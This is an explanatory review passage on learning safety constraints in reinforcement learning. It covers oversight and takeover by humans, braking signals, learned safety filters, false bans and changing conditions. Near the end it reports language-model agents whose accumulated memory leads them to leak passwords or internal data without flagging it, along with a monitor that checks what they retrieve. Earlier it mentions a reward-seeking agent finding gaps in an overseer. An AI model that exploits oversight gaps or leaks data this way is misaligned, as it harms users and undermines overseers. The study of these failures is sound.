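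Supervision takes the least human time per catastrophe observed while the agent still attempts catastrophes often. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that deliberately look for catastrophes early in training, and calling the person only when the agent approaches an unfamiliar region. Either would reduce the number of uneventful frames the person has to watch, but the second requires a detector that never misses a new danger.

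All the catastrophes in these games were also *locally avoidable*, meaning that a correction just before the event was enough to prevent it. By contrast, once the car heading towards a wall is 6 metres away at speed 4, it is already too late for an overseer to intervene. To intervene in time, the overseer would have to understand braking distances, and events would have to unfold slowly enough for a person to react.

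More recent methods learn more from the moment when a person takes over. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) trains a world model to predict the probability of a takeover, so that one intervention on a robot hand can help the policy avoid similar situations later. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method that gives a negative reward when an intervention begins, without assuming that the person's next movements are good. This precaution is sensible because *Q-OIL* (2026) found that real corrections were often suboptimal and could conflict with what the robot was learning.

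In *UniIntervene++*, a second learning agent decides when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, with a person as a backup. This reduces the hours that person spends watching, but when either of them intervenes, there is no record of whether the original action would have caused damage.

### Emergency braking as a training signal

An automatic brake can provide similar warnings without a person. Srouji, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *SAFER*, trained a wheeled robot in a real office this way. Its brake engages if the robot's predicted path hits an obstacle within the time

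$$t_p = t_r + \frac{v}{2a_{\max}},$$

where $t_r$ is a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, $v$ the speed and $a_{\max}$ the maximum braking rate. At 0.5 metres per second and a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, $t_p$ is 0.35 seconds, so the brake engages about 18 centimetres before the obstacle.

The learning algorithm subtracts 35 from the reward for each emergency stop, and smaller amounts for driving slowly, passing close to obstacles or deviating from the operator's commands. The policy takes over when the robot would hit something within twice $t_p$, early enough to steer around it. The robot then tests 25 commands close to the one the policy suggests and uses the best one. During training, a human driver sometimes tried to crash the robot. This produced many warnings but, because of the brake, few collisions.

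Once training was complete, an experienced operator drove the robot for an hour with each of five systems, in a part of the office that was new to the robot. In a second test, the operator spent ten minutes trying to crash it.

| System | Collisions in one hour | Emergency stops in one hour | Collisions in ten minutes of crash attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety system | 14 | none available | not tested |
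| Brake only | 4 | 27 | 5 |
| Brake and conventional search | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Brake and learned policy | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Brake, learned policy and small search (SAFER) | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The difference between 14 collisions and 1 is convincing, but the last three systems differ by only one or two collisions, with a single drive each. The learned policy alone did no better than the conventional search, which examined 2,500 commands without learning from the brake. Learning provided a good starting point for a much smaller search, which cut the computing time from 100 to 20 milliseconds.

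An emergency stop can be a false alarm, which Srouji and colleagues accept because they want the signal to be conservative. Missed alarms are harder to deal with, because if no sensor registers a glass door, the brake does not engage and the policy receives no warning. The team had anticipated glass and added ultrasonic sensors to detect it. A human overseer can also miss hazards, whereas a collision can reveal one that nobody expected. The system also assumes that obstacles do not move. It avoided a person walking towards it in 28 of 30 trials, but hit the person once.

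### Failures inside a model

Simulated crashes damage no hardware, but the simulator may be wrong about exactly what causes a real crash. Gandhi and colleagues argue that simulated training works in empty corridors, where perspective is a good guide, but is inadequate in cluttered rooms. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* similarly argues that simulation reduces the number of real mistakes a robot hand makes, but that a new hand or task still requires learning on the real machine.

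Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, let the robot learn its own simulator and treat the parts it is unsure of as dangerous. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, combines SafeOpt's direction of growth with neural networks that can handle many more dimensions. It needs a definition of failure and some initial data, and then repeats a cycle:

1. **Train the model.** Seven neural networks learn to predict the next state. Where they disagree, the robot has too little data, and the method marks the region as uncertain.
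2. **Train the safety filter.** The filter practises only inside the model. It earns 1 for every step in a safe and certain region and loses 100 if it leaves, whether by failing or by entering an uncertain region. A small extra penalty discourages it from restricting more actions than necessary.
3. **Train the policy.** The policy practises in the model and in the real environment, while the filter replaces each dangerous action with the nearest permitted one.
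4. **Open new regions.** The new data improve the model, the networks agree over a larger region, and the next filter can permit more.

For a cart balancing a pole, the final filter allowed any push when the pole was near upright and moving slowly. As the pole tilted further or moved faster, the filter allowed only pushes in the direction that could keep the pole from falling.

Eisele and colleagues tested the method on this cart, which had to reach a distant goal, and on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state variables. They ran each experiment ten times. On the cart task, Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure during training. Three other methods had at least 100 times as many: a Lagrangian method (PPO-Lagrangian), an earlier learned filter (DH-RL) and a model-based method with no safety mechanism (Infoprop-Dyna). Dyna-SAuR also reduced failures at least a hundredfold on Walker.

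Dyna-SAuR earned more reward than the two safe methods on the cart and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian on Walker. Infoprop-Dyna earned the most on both tasks, so safety still meant less reward.

The failure count starts only after the initial data collection, which took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for Walker. PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL trained for the same number of steps before their failures were counted, so the comparison leaves out their earliest failures as well. Walker's initial data came from a partly trained agent that could already balance and step forward, so Dyna-SAuR's total also omits any falls that agent had while learning to balance. The result therefore shows how to extend existing experience with very few failures, but gives less guidance on how to obtain the first experience safely.

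On the cart task, the certain region grew from the starting area to the goal. On Walker it grew less, and the reward hardly improved during training, which Eisele and colleagues regard as a limitation in high-dimensional problems. A danger can also go undetected when the networks agree. If all seven were trained on many clear sensor readings followed by open floor, they may all predict that the space behind the glass door is open too.

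### When a failure is worth its price

Suppose a crash in training costs $c$, and its lesson, if it holds up later, will prevent $n$ crashes that would each cost $C$. If the lesson holds up with probability $q$, paying for the crash makes sense only when

$$q\,n\,C > c,$$

and when no cheaper source would teach the same thing. A slow bump that costs 1 and has an even chance of preventing four crashes that cost 50 each is a bargain, with an expected saving of 100. If the same lesson requires a full-speed crash that costs 500, it isn't worth buying.

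Failures can require human help as well as break parts. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) focuses on failures that a robot cannot fix on its own. A gripper that misses an object can try again, but if it pushes the object out of reach, someone has to come over. The method uses a world model and a recovery policy to avoid such failures, and it substantially reduced how often people had to step in while a real robot arm was learning. A failure budget could likewise give more weight to a fall that needs a technician than to one the robot can recover from, although the version by Marco and colleagues counts all failures equally.

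The finite-exposure bounds assume that the agent can try again, and the inequality above assumes that money can settle the loss. Neither assumption holds when a failure could permanently injure a patient or pedestrian. In these cases, designers have to start from known safe behaviour and accept that finding a better treatment or a faster route may require risks they are unwilling to take.

How well a Blocker's training transfers depends partly on how varied the danger is. In Pong, where the danger was simple, the Blocker needed only 120 examples. After training on one agent, it stopped every catastrophe by several others, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, where the danger was more varied, the early Blocker had gaps that a reward-seeking agent could find, and it eventually failed even with the agent that had supplied its training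 data.

How useful a collision is also depends on what the robot records. If the robot bumps into a glass door at low speed and stores only where the collision happened, that record is useful until somebody moves the door or the robot enters another room. If it also stores the camera images from its approach, the same collision may help it recognise other glass doors, and could be many times more useful.

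## How learned constraints go wrong and how they are corrected

If somebody removes the glass door, the learned constraint wrongly forbids driving through the doorway. The robot never tries it, so it collects no data that contradict the constraint. If somebody adds a glass door to a doorway that the robot uses every day, the robot learns of the danger when it crashes into the door.

A robot that learns only from its own experience has to collide at least once to discover each danger its constraints missed, and it keeps most of the constraints that wrongly forbid safe behavior. Its constraints therefore tend to become too strict over time, even if both kinds of error were equally common at first.

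### The hot stove effect

People make the same mistake when they avoid something that once went badly and so never find out that it was bad luck. Researchers in psychology and finance call this the *hot stove effect*. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that trying something less often after a bad experience is enough to cause the bias, whereas earlier theorists assumed that people stop trying it altogether.

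In Denrell's example, a learner samples an option whose payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After two trials, the learner makes ten more if the average payoff so far is positive, but only one more if it is negative. The learner's belief is the average of all the payoffs it has received. Across many learners, the average belief is −0.141 rather than 0, and 58.7% of them end up too pessimistic.

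The bias arises because the first two trials count for more after a bad start. If they average 1, ten further trials dilute them and the expected final belief is 2/12, or 0.17. If they average −1, a single further trial leaves the expected belief at −2/3. With $k$ first trials, then $h$ more after a good start or $l$ more after a bad one, and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average belief is

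$$-\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}.$$

A ban is the extreme case, $l=0$, because the robot makes no further trials. In the example, the average belief would then be −0.235, and about 68% of learners would stay too pessimistic.

The learners in this example give an average of three trials the same weight as an average of twelve, but correcting that does not remove the effect. Denrell also studies Bayesian learners, who know how the true values are distributed and weight each observation properly. Their beliefs are correct on average, but most are too low. When the true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, 53.4% of these learners end with a negative belief. With noisier payoffs (a variance of 5 instead of 1), the share is 57.7%. Learners with negative beliefs have less data, so their beliefs are milder, and a smaller number of stronger positive beliefs balance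 them out.

A safety critic can go wrong much like Denrell's learners. If it overestimates the risk of a sharp turn, the robot stops turning sharply and the estimate stays too high. An underestimate is eventually corrected, because the robot keeps turning sharply until it crashes. But a neural network can also revise its estimate for a forbidden action after trying similar ones, whereas Denrell's learners learn about an option only by trying it.

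The comparison fails for the strict first-crash rule with a perfect damage signal, because bad luck then cannot cause a wrong ban. Denrell's learners become less biased as trials accumulate, whereas a permanent ban prevents the trials that could correct it. Designers may also want some pessimism, since ten wrong bans can be less harmful than one crash.

Retesting forbidden actions more often than permitted ones would introduce its own bias. Denrell proves that learners who sample more after a poor start become too optimistic on average, so a constraint learned this way would permit some dangerous actions.

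Permanent bans also make sense for some hazards. *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (2016) considers an action that switches between harmful and harmless after every $n$ uses. A Q-learning agent with a constant step size of 0.25 replaces a quarter of its old estimate at each use. After ten harmless uses, only about 6% of the old estimate is left, so the agent keeps using the action when it becomes harmful again. The paper therefore looks for agents that avoid such an action forever. A robot that always avoids a glass door is safe when the door is shut, but it also never goes through when the door is open.

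### One false report in a thousand

Damage signals can be wrong, as when an impact sensor fires because the robot has rolled over a cable. Suppose each trial of a safe action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a false signal, and the system permanently forbids an action after one signal. Under these assumptions, the probability that a safe action is still allowed after $n$ trials is $0.999^n$.

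| Trials of a safe action | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is still allowed | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.007 |

The robot tends to lose the actions it uses most, and those are often the ones it needs most.

In the barrier table of Castellano and colleagues, false bans can also spread from one state to another. Once false reports have forbidden every action in a state, the next time the robot enters that state, the update also forbids the action that led there, just as it would after a real crash. Each state in their room experiment had eight actions. If all eight are safe, the probability that false reports have forbidden all of them is 2.6% after 1,000 trials of each and 67% after 3,000. Their simulated robot made up to about 7,000 trials per state–action pair while learning the barrier. A real robot with this sensor would have forbidden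 almost every safe action by then.

Missing reports do much less harm. If the sensor misses one crash in ten, the rule takes an average of 1.1 crashes, instead of one, to forbid an action that always causes damage.

Requiring two reports before banning an action raises the probability of keeping a safe action for 1,000 trials from 0.37 to 0.74, and requiring three raises it to 0.92. But the robot then crashes two or three times before it bans an unsafe action, and false reports still add up if it runs long enough. The sequential test avoids this build-up because harmless trials lower an action's score, but it also needs several real crashes to reject an unsafe action.

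### What an intervention hides

A safety filter removes evidence even when it is right to intervene. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter $\phi$, which leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. When the policy proposes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state follows the probabilities

$$P\big(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)\big).$$

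The data therefore contain nothing about what the blocked action would have done.

A perfect filter doesn't need that information, because its definition assumes that the exact set of safe states is known. A learned filter has only an estimate of that set. If it intervenes 100 times in a week and the robot never collides with anything, it may have prevented 100 crashes or blocked 100 harmless movements, and the log would look the same. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of a filter's usefulness.

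Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, point out that operating data record outcomes only for the actions a system has taken. Claims about other actions need explicit causal assumptions, supported where possible by simulations or experiments. An experiment could allow a random sample of blocked actions. If 300 are tried without a collision, the designers can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of such actions are dangerous. But if half of them are dangerous, there is a 7 in 8 chance of a crash within the first three trials. A simulator avoids real crashes, but its results are reliable only if it is accurate about the situations in doubt.

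*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) notes that interventions can also push a robot into states that its training demonstrations hardly cover. If an arm has only ever approached a shelf from the front, its policy may not be able to continue after the filter has moved it to one side. Braking along the planned path avoids this problem, but then the robot cannot get around an obstacle. The paper instead trains the policy on demonstrations that complete the same task along different paths, so people have to record more varied demonstrations.

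### Causes that the sensors do not show

A robot may miss some dangers only because it has not yet experienced the failure, and more experience will reveal them. More experience helps much less when the robot's sensors cannot show what causes the failure. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) built two such cases for filters that evaluate actions inside a world model.

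In the first, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The team used 180 recorded lifts to train one world model on ordinary camera images and another on camera and thermal images. A third received only camera images but also had to predict the matching thermal images during training. The table shows the results of 20 trials with each model. The last column gives the average brightness of the wax in the thermal image when the filter intervened, and a value of 0.75 counts as overheated.

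| World model | Pan lifted | Brightness at intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 15% | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Camera and thermal images | 100% | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Camera only, trained to predict thermal images | 100% | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

The camera-only filter often intervened well before the limit, but its safety policy usually left the pan on the hotplate. In one recording where the pan was lifted, the filter's world model wrongly predicted that this would end in overheating. So the filter could detect that it needed to act without having learned which action would help.

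Ordinary accuracy would have made the camera look adequate. A simple classifier that used only camera images labelled 87% of them correctly. Its balanced accuracy, which gives safe and overheated wax equal weight, was only 63%. Kim and colleagues therefore also estimate how much of the uncertainty about safety an observation removes:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the safety label $Y$ before the observation $X$, and $I(Y;X)$ is the reduction that $X$ brings. The result was 0.22 for the camera and 0.80 for the thermal images.

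Predicting thermal images during training seems to have taught the world model that lifting the pan reduces the danger. It did not add temperature information to the camera images, for which the measure was still only 0.15. The resulting filter always lifted the pan, but earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures, so a robot that has to heat something to a set temperature would often stop too soon.

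In the second case, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill once it had happened, but not whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only world model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once.

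Kim and colleagues then used these 50 spills to choose a threshold for each filter that would let through no more than about 12% of spills, using the same kind of conformal calibration as in AnySafe. The camera-only filter had to block any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, and the filter with touch only those at 24% or more. Both filters let the arm pour from a full bottle in 14% of trials. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the camera-only filter allowed it in 18% of trials and the filter with touch in 60%.

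Calibration therefore replaced most of the missed dangers with wrongly forbidden actions. It also required 50 real spills, which is acceptable with rice, but 50 vehicle crashes would not be. Both remedies depended on the researchers knowing what was hidden. They installed a thermal camera because they knew temperature mattered, and they recorded failures with full bottles because they knew the contents did.

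### Measuring how much safe behaviour a filter blocks

A world model can also discard information about a hazard that the camera does capture. Its encoder learns to keep whatever helps predict the next latent state, which may leave out something that matters for safety. If a safe situation and a dangerous one have the same latent state, any filter that uses this state must treat them alike, so it will either miss the danger or block a safe action.

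*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* quantifies this as the *overlap*. The method groups recorded actions with similar latent states and similar movements, and the overlap is the share of all safe actions that are in a group with at least one dangerous action. If the records contain 1,000 safe actions and 300 of them share a group with a dangerous one, the overlap is 30%. A filter that makes one decision per group and blocks every recorded dangerous action must also block at least those 300 safe actions.

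In the test, a simulated ball had to roll through a U-shaped maze with a block in a different place in each episode. The camera images showed the block, but the position and speed readings did not include it. The researchers compared the three ways of using safety labels mentioned earlier and set every filter's threshold to accept about 2% of all dangerous actions.

| Latent state used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions blocked | Dangers from the block missed | Goals reached | Wall contacts |
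|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | – | 72% | 37% |
| Finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% | 1% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% | 0% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% | 6% |

The finished world model retained almost no information about the block. The researchers tested it on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The world model's filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The filter with the separate encoder blocked the dangerous action and allowed the safe one in 86% of pairs.

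All three filters met the limit of letting through at most 2% of dangers, but the filter on the finished world model missed 15% of the dangers caused by the block. It still met the limit because the limit applies to all dangers together, and most of them came from walls. The same filter also blocked 30% of safe actions. Tightening its threshold to let through only 0.2% of dangers would have raised that share to 67%.

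With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter, but 6% of episodes ended with the ball touching a wall, compared with 1% or none for the other two filters. Part of the difference may be because the ball could move more freely, since the other two filters stopped it before it reached a goal in more than 60% of episodes.

The overlap depends on how finely the method divides the data. With twice as many groups of latent states, it fell to between 84% and 86% for the finished world model and to 37% for the separate encoder. Measuring the overlap also requires knowing what the blocked actions would have done. The researchers got this from 3,000 simulated episodes of random actions without a filter, in which about 17% of the actions led to a contact. Collecting the same data on a real robot would involve roughly 30,000 dangerous actions.

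### Margins that follow the prediction error

World models also make mistakes in situations unlike their training data, and disagreement between several models, the warning sign in Dyna-SAuR, does not always reveal them. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The models disagreed no more inside the zone than outside it, and a filter that relied on disagreement let the car crash. A filter that checked whether its safety values were consistent with each other also let the car crash, because those values came from the same faulty predictions and could be consistent but wrong.

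Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the robot then observes. The error at step $t$ is the distance between the predicted latent state $\hat z_t$ and the one that the encoder derives from the new observation:

$$e_t = \lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert.$$

The filter uses recent errors to set a radius $q$ and takes the worst safety value within that distance of the next prediction:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert\le q} V(z).$$

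Suppose the predicted state has a safety value of 0.4, and the safety policy takes over when the lowest value within a certain radius of that state is 0.15 or below. While predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the lowest value within it might be 0.35, so the robot carries on. After several bad predictions, the radius is larger and might include a state with a value of 0.1, so the safety policy takes over.

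Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the radius. Designers choose how often the error may exceed it, and Cao and Bansal chose 20% of steps, so the radius starts from the 80th percentile of past errors. The percentile rises by 4 points each time an error exceeds the radius and falls by 1 point each time an error stays within it, so the two effects cancel out when one error in five exceeds the radius. A fixed upper limit, set from earlier recordings, keeps the filter from considering physically meaningless states.

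Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the error exceeds the radius. At the settings of their main simulation, with a probability of at least 95%, this happens on no more than a share

$$0.2+0.1+\frac{17}{T}$$

of the steps in a run of $T$ steps. For a run of 100 steps, the bound is 47%, so it allows the radius to be too small almost half the time. It also concerns prediction errors and not collisions, and Cao and Bansal state that their method has no formal safety guarantee.

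The experiments are more encouraging. In the slippery zone, the error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time. In another simulation, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The new method had the fewest failures under normal conditions. When the researchers delayed the camera images or changed the world model's time step, the new method completed the task most often. The filter based on disagreement had fewer failures in those conditions, but it often stalled.

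The researchers replayed recorded throws, including some that missed, from a real robot arm throwing a tomato into a bin. When the images were delayed, the new method prevented twice as many misses as the next best one. The replays did not test how the robot would have continued its task after an intervention.

The extra caution left more runs unfinished in the simulation, because the task policy had not learned to continue after the safety policy moved the arm away. Each decision on the real arm took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters. The method also reacts only after a prediction has failed. If a world model predicts that the sensors will detect no obstacle in front of a glass door, and they detect none, the prediction error stays near zero until the robot hits the glass.

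### When the machine or its surroundings change

A constraint that was correct when the robot learned it can become wrong later. In the earlier example of a car driving towards a wall, braking lowered the speed by 1 metre per step. At speed 4, the car could stop from 10 metres but not from 6. If the brakes wear out and lower the speed by only 0.5, braking at 10 metres, which the table allows, ends in a crash, and the table gains a new mark. If the car instead gets new brakes that lower the speed by 2, it could stop from 6 metres, but the table forbids both actions there, so the car never tests this. Specification repair would not remove the unnecessary ban, because repair begins with an event that contradicts an assumption, and the ban causes no such event.

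*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that constraints fixed at design time can become outdated or overly conservative. Tomashevskiy (2026) adds in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* that even when the system can work out the right new constraint, conditions may change faster than the agent can adapt to it.

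Tomashevskiy's method estimates current conditions, predicts how they will change, and adjusts the limits in advance. In heavier traffic, for example, a car must keep a larger gap. The method also compares how fast conditions are changing with how fast the agent has adapted before. The ratio of the two is $\rho$, and if it exceeds 1, the limits become stricter. Finally, the method divides the remaining safety budget $B$ among the remaining $N$ steps:

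$$\tau = \frac{B}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha R+\beta\max(0,\rho-1)}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the cost allowed at the next step, $R$ is the predicted risk, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. With a budget of 2 for 100 steps, the car may incur a cost of 0.02 per step in calm conditions and 0.01 when $\alpha R$ reaches 1.

In the test, a simulated car merged onto a motorway while the traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the sensor noise changed.

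| Constraints | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165.1 | 177.6 |
| Fixed | 4.76 | 119.5 |
| Adaptive | 1.55 | 109.7 |

The fixed constraints prevented 97% of the violations. Adapting them to traffic conditions removed about two thirds of the rest and reduced the reward by a further 8%. However, the method read those conditions directly from the simulator. A real car would have to infer them from its sensors, and a mistake could relax the constraints when traffic was getting heavier. Tomashevskiy notes that inaccurate detection or prediction can produce constraints that no longer match what safety requires.

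Violations can also rise when the constraint is still correct. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated running robot with a fixed speed limit, and removed or restored one of its legs after every million steps. All the methods whose costs they plotted broke the limit more often just after a change. The policies had learned to stay under the limit with one body, and that skill only partly transferred to the next.

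In another of their tests, a robot arm had to do a series of tasks without tipping over a coffee mug. With constrained policy optimisation, violations jumped when the task changed from turning a tap to pressing a button. They jumped again when the button task returned, so the agent had not retained what it had learned about avoiding them. The researchers then combined a penalty for violations with a technique that discourages changes to network weights that earlier tasks relied on. This prevented the jumps and cut the total cost of violations by more than half, but the arm completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% before.

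They also tried protecting only weights linked to high reward and low cost, so that the network could more easily forget unsafe behaviour. This did not reliably reduce violations. In all these tests, the agent was told when the task or the robot changed, but in practice it would often not be told about a worn brake or a new glass door.

### Memories that can be rechecked or dropped

Constraints would be easier to correct if each one were stored with the evidence for it. Ma and colleagues propose that a robot's memory of a failure or near miss should include the situation, the action, the consequence, any recovery, the assumptions that turned out to be wrong, the source, the time and a confidence level. The system could then recheck a memory, reduce its weight or delete it when sensors, policies or rules change. Their paper reports no experiments.

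Unlike a mark in a barrier table, such a record links a ban to its cause. For the glass door, it might show that the crash happened at the north doorway in March, that the door was shut and that the distance sensor did not detect it. If a camera later shows an empty door frame, the system has a reason to lift the ban. If the designers replace the distance sensor, they can find every ban that depended on the old one.

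Rechecking bans by driving at the obstacles again can cause many collisions. If 95 of a robot's 100 bans are still correct, testing all of them could cause 95 collisions to free five actions. With records of the bans, the designers could start with the most doubtful ones, such as those based on a single report or made before the furniture moved, and test them at low speed.

Automatic expiry saves this effort, but it makes the system forget its crashes, as the deep Q-network did. If every ban lapses after a month, the robot has to rediscover each permanent hazard every month. Ma and colleagues warn that too much forgetting can cause repeated failures, but they don't settle how a system should decide when to rely on an old memory.

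### When stored experience causes violations

Agents built on language models often keep notes about past tasks and look them up later. In SafeCoEvo, lessons learned from safety feedback made such agents safer, but ordinary notes can make them less safe. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that agents broke safety rules more often as they accumulated harmless experience, with no attacker involved.

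To show this, the researchers kept the test questions fixed, because a rise in violations over time can have other causes. In a stream of real emails from the energy company Enron, violations rose even for an agent without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. The researchers filled an office assistant's memory with the first 200 interactions from a stream, asked 40 questions without saving the answers, and repeated this with the first 400, 600 and so on. They counted a violation only if the answer was unsafe, the same model gave a safe answer without memory, and the unsafe content could be traced to something in the memory.

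One study tested eight kinds of memory on the Enron emails and on two artificial streams, one from a medical practice and one from a university office. In the artificial streams, violation rates rose to between 30% and 50% for memories that searched widely through old material, but stayed mostly between 10% and 20% for a memory limited to recent interactions. Shuffling the order of the interactions changed some of the rates but did not remove the trend, so the main cause was the amount of stored material. The questions came from a set that had caused trouble in a pilot run, so these rates are higher than an office would see. Rates for randomly chosen questions were lower but followed the same trend.

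Some violations resembled an outdated constraint. In one, the assistant used an old postal code from its memory, although an email thread had corrected it. In others, it revealed internal figures to an outside party, or combined two employees' severance payments into a promise to a third employee.

The researchers also tested agents that can run commands on a user's computer. Each agent had a note it had written about a routine task, and following the note could expose a password. The researchers added up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated, harmless work to each agent's memory. Violations increased with the amount of added text in all seven combinations of model and platform, although the note had not changed. No agent flagged the problem. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that the extra text drew attention away from safety instructions and made handling passwords seem routine.

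One correction is a monitor that checks what the agent has retrieved before the agent writes an answer. It caught 97% of violations in the medical stream and 98% in the university stream, but the reported scores imply that only about 54% of its alarms in the medical stream and 40% in the university stream were correct. After an alarm, the system can remove the suspect item, answer without any memory or ask for verification. Because so many alarms are false, many of these steps would be unnecessary, and some would withhold information that the agent needed.

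Keeping only recent memories was the simplest protection in these tests, and it suits facts such as postal codes, where a new one replaces the old. A robot would need a different policy for its collision records, because a crash from a year ago may be the only evidence that a doorway contains glass.
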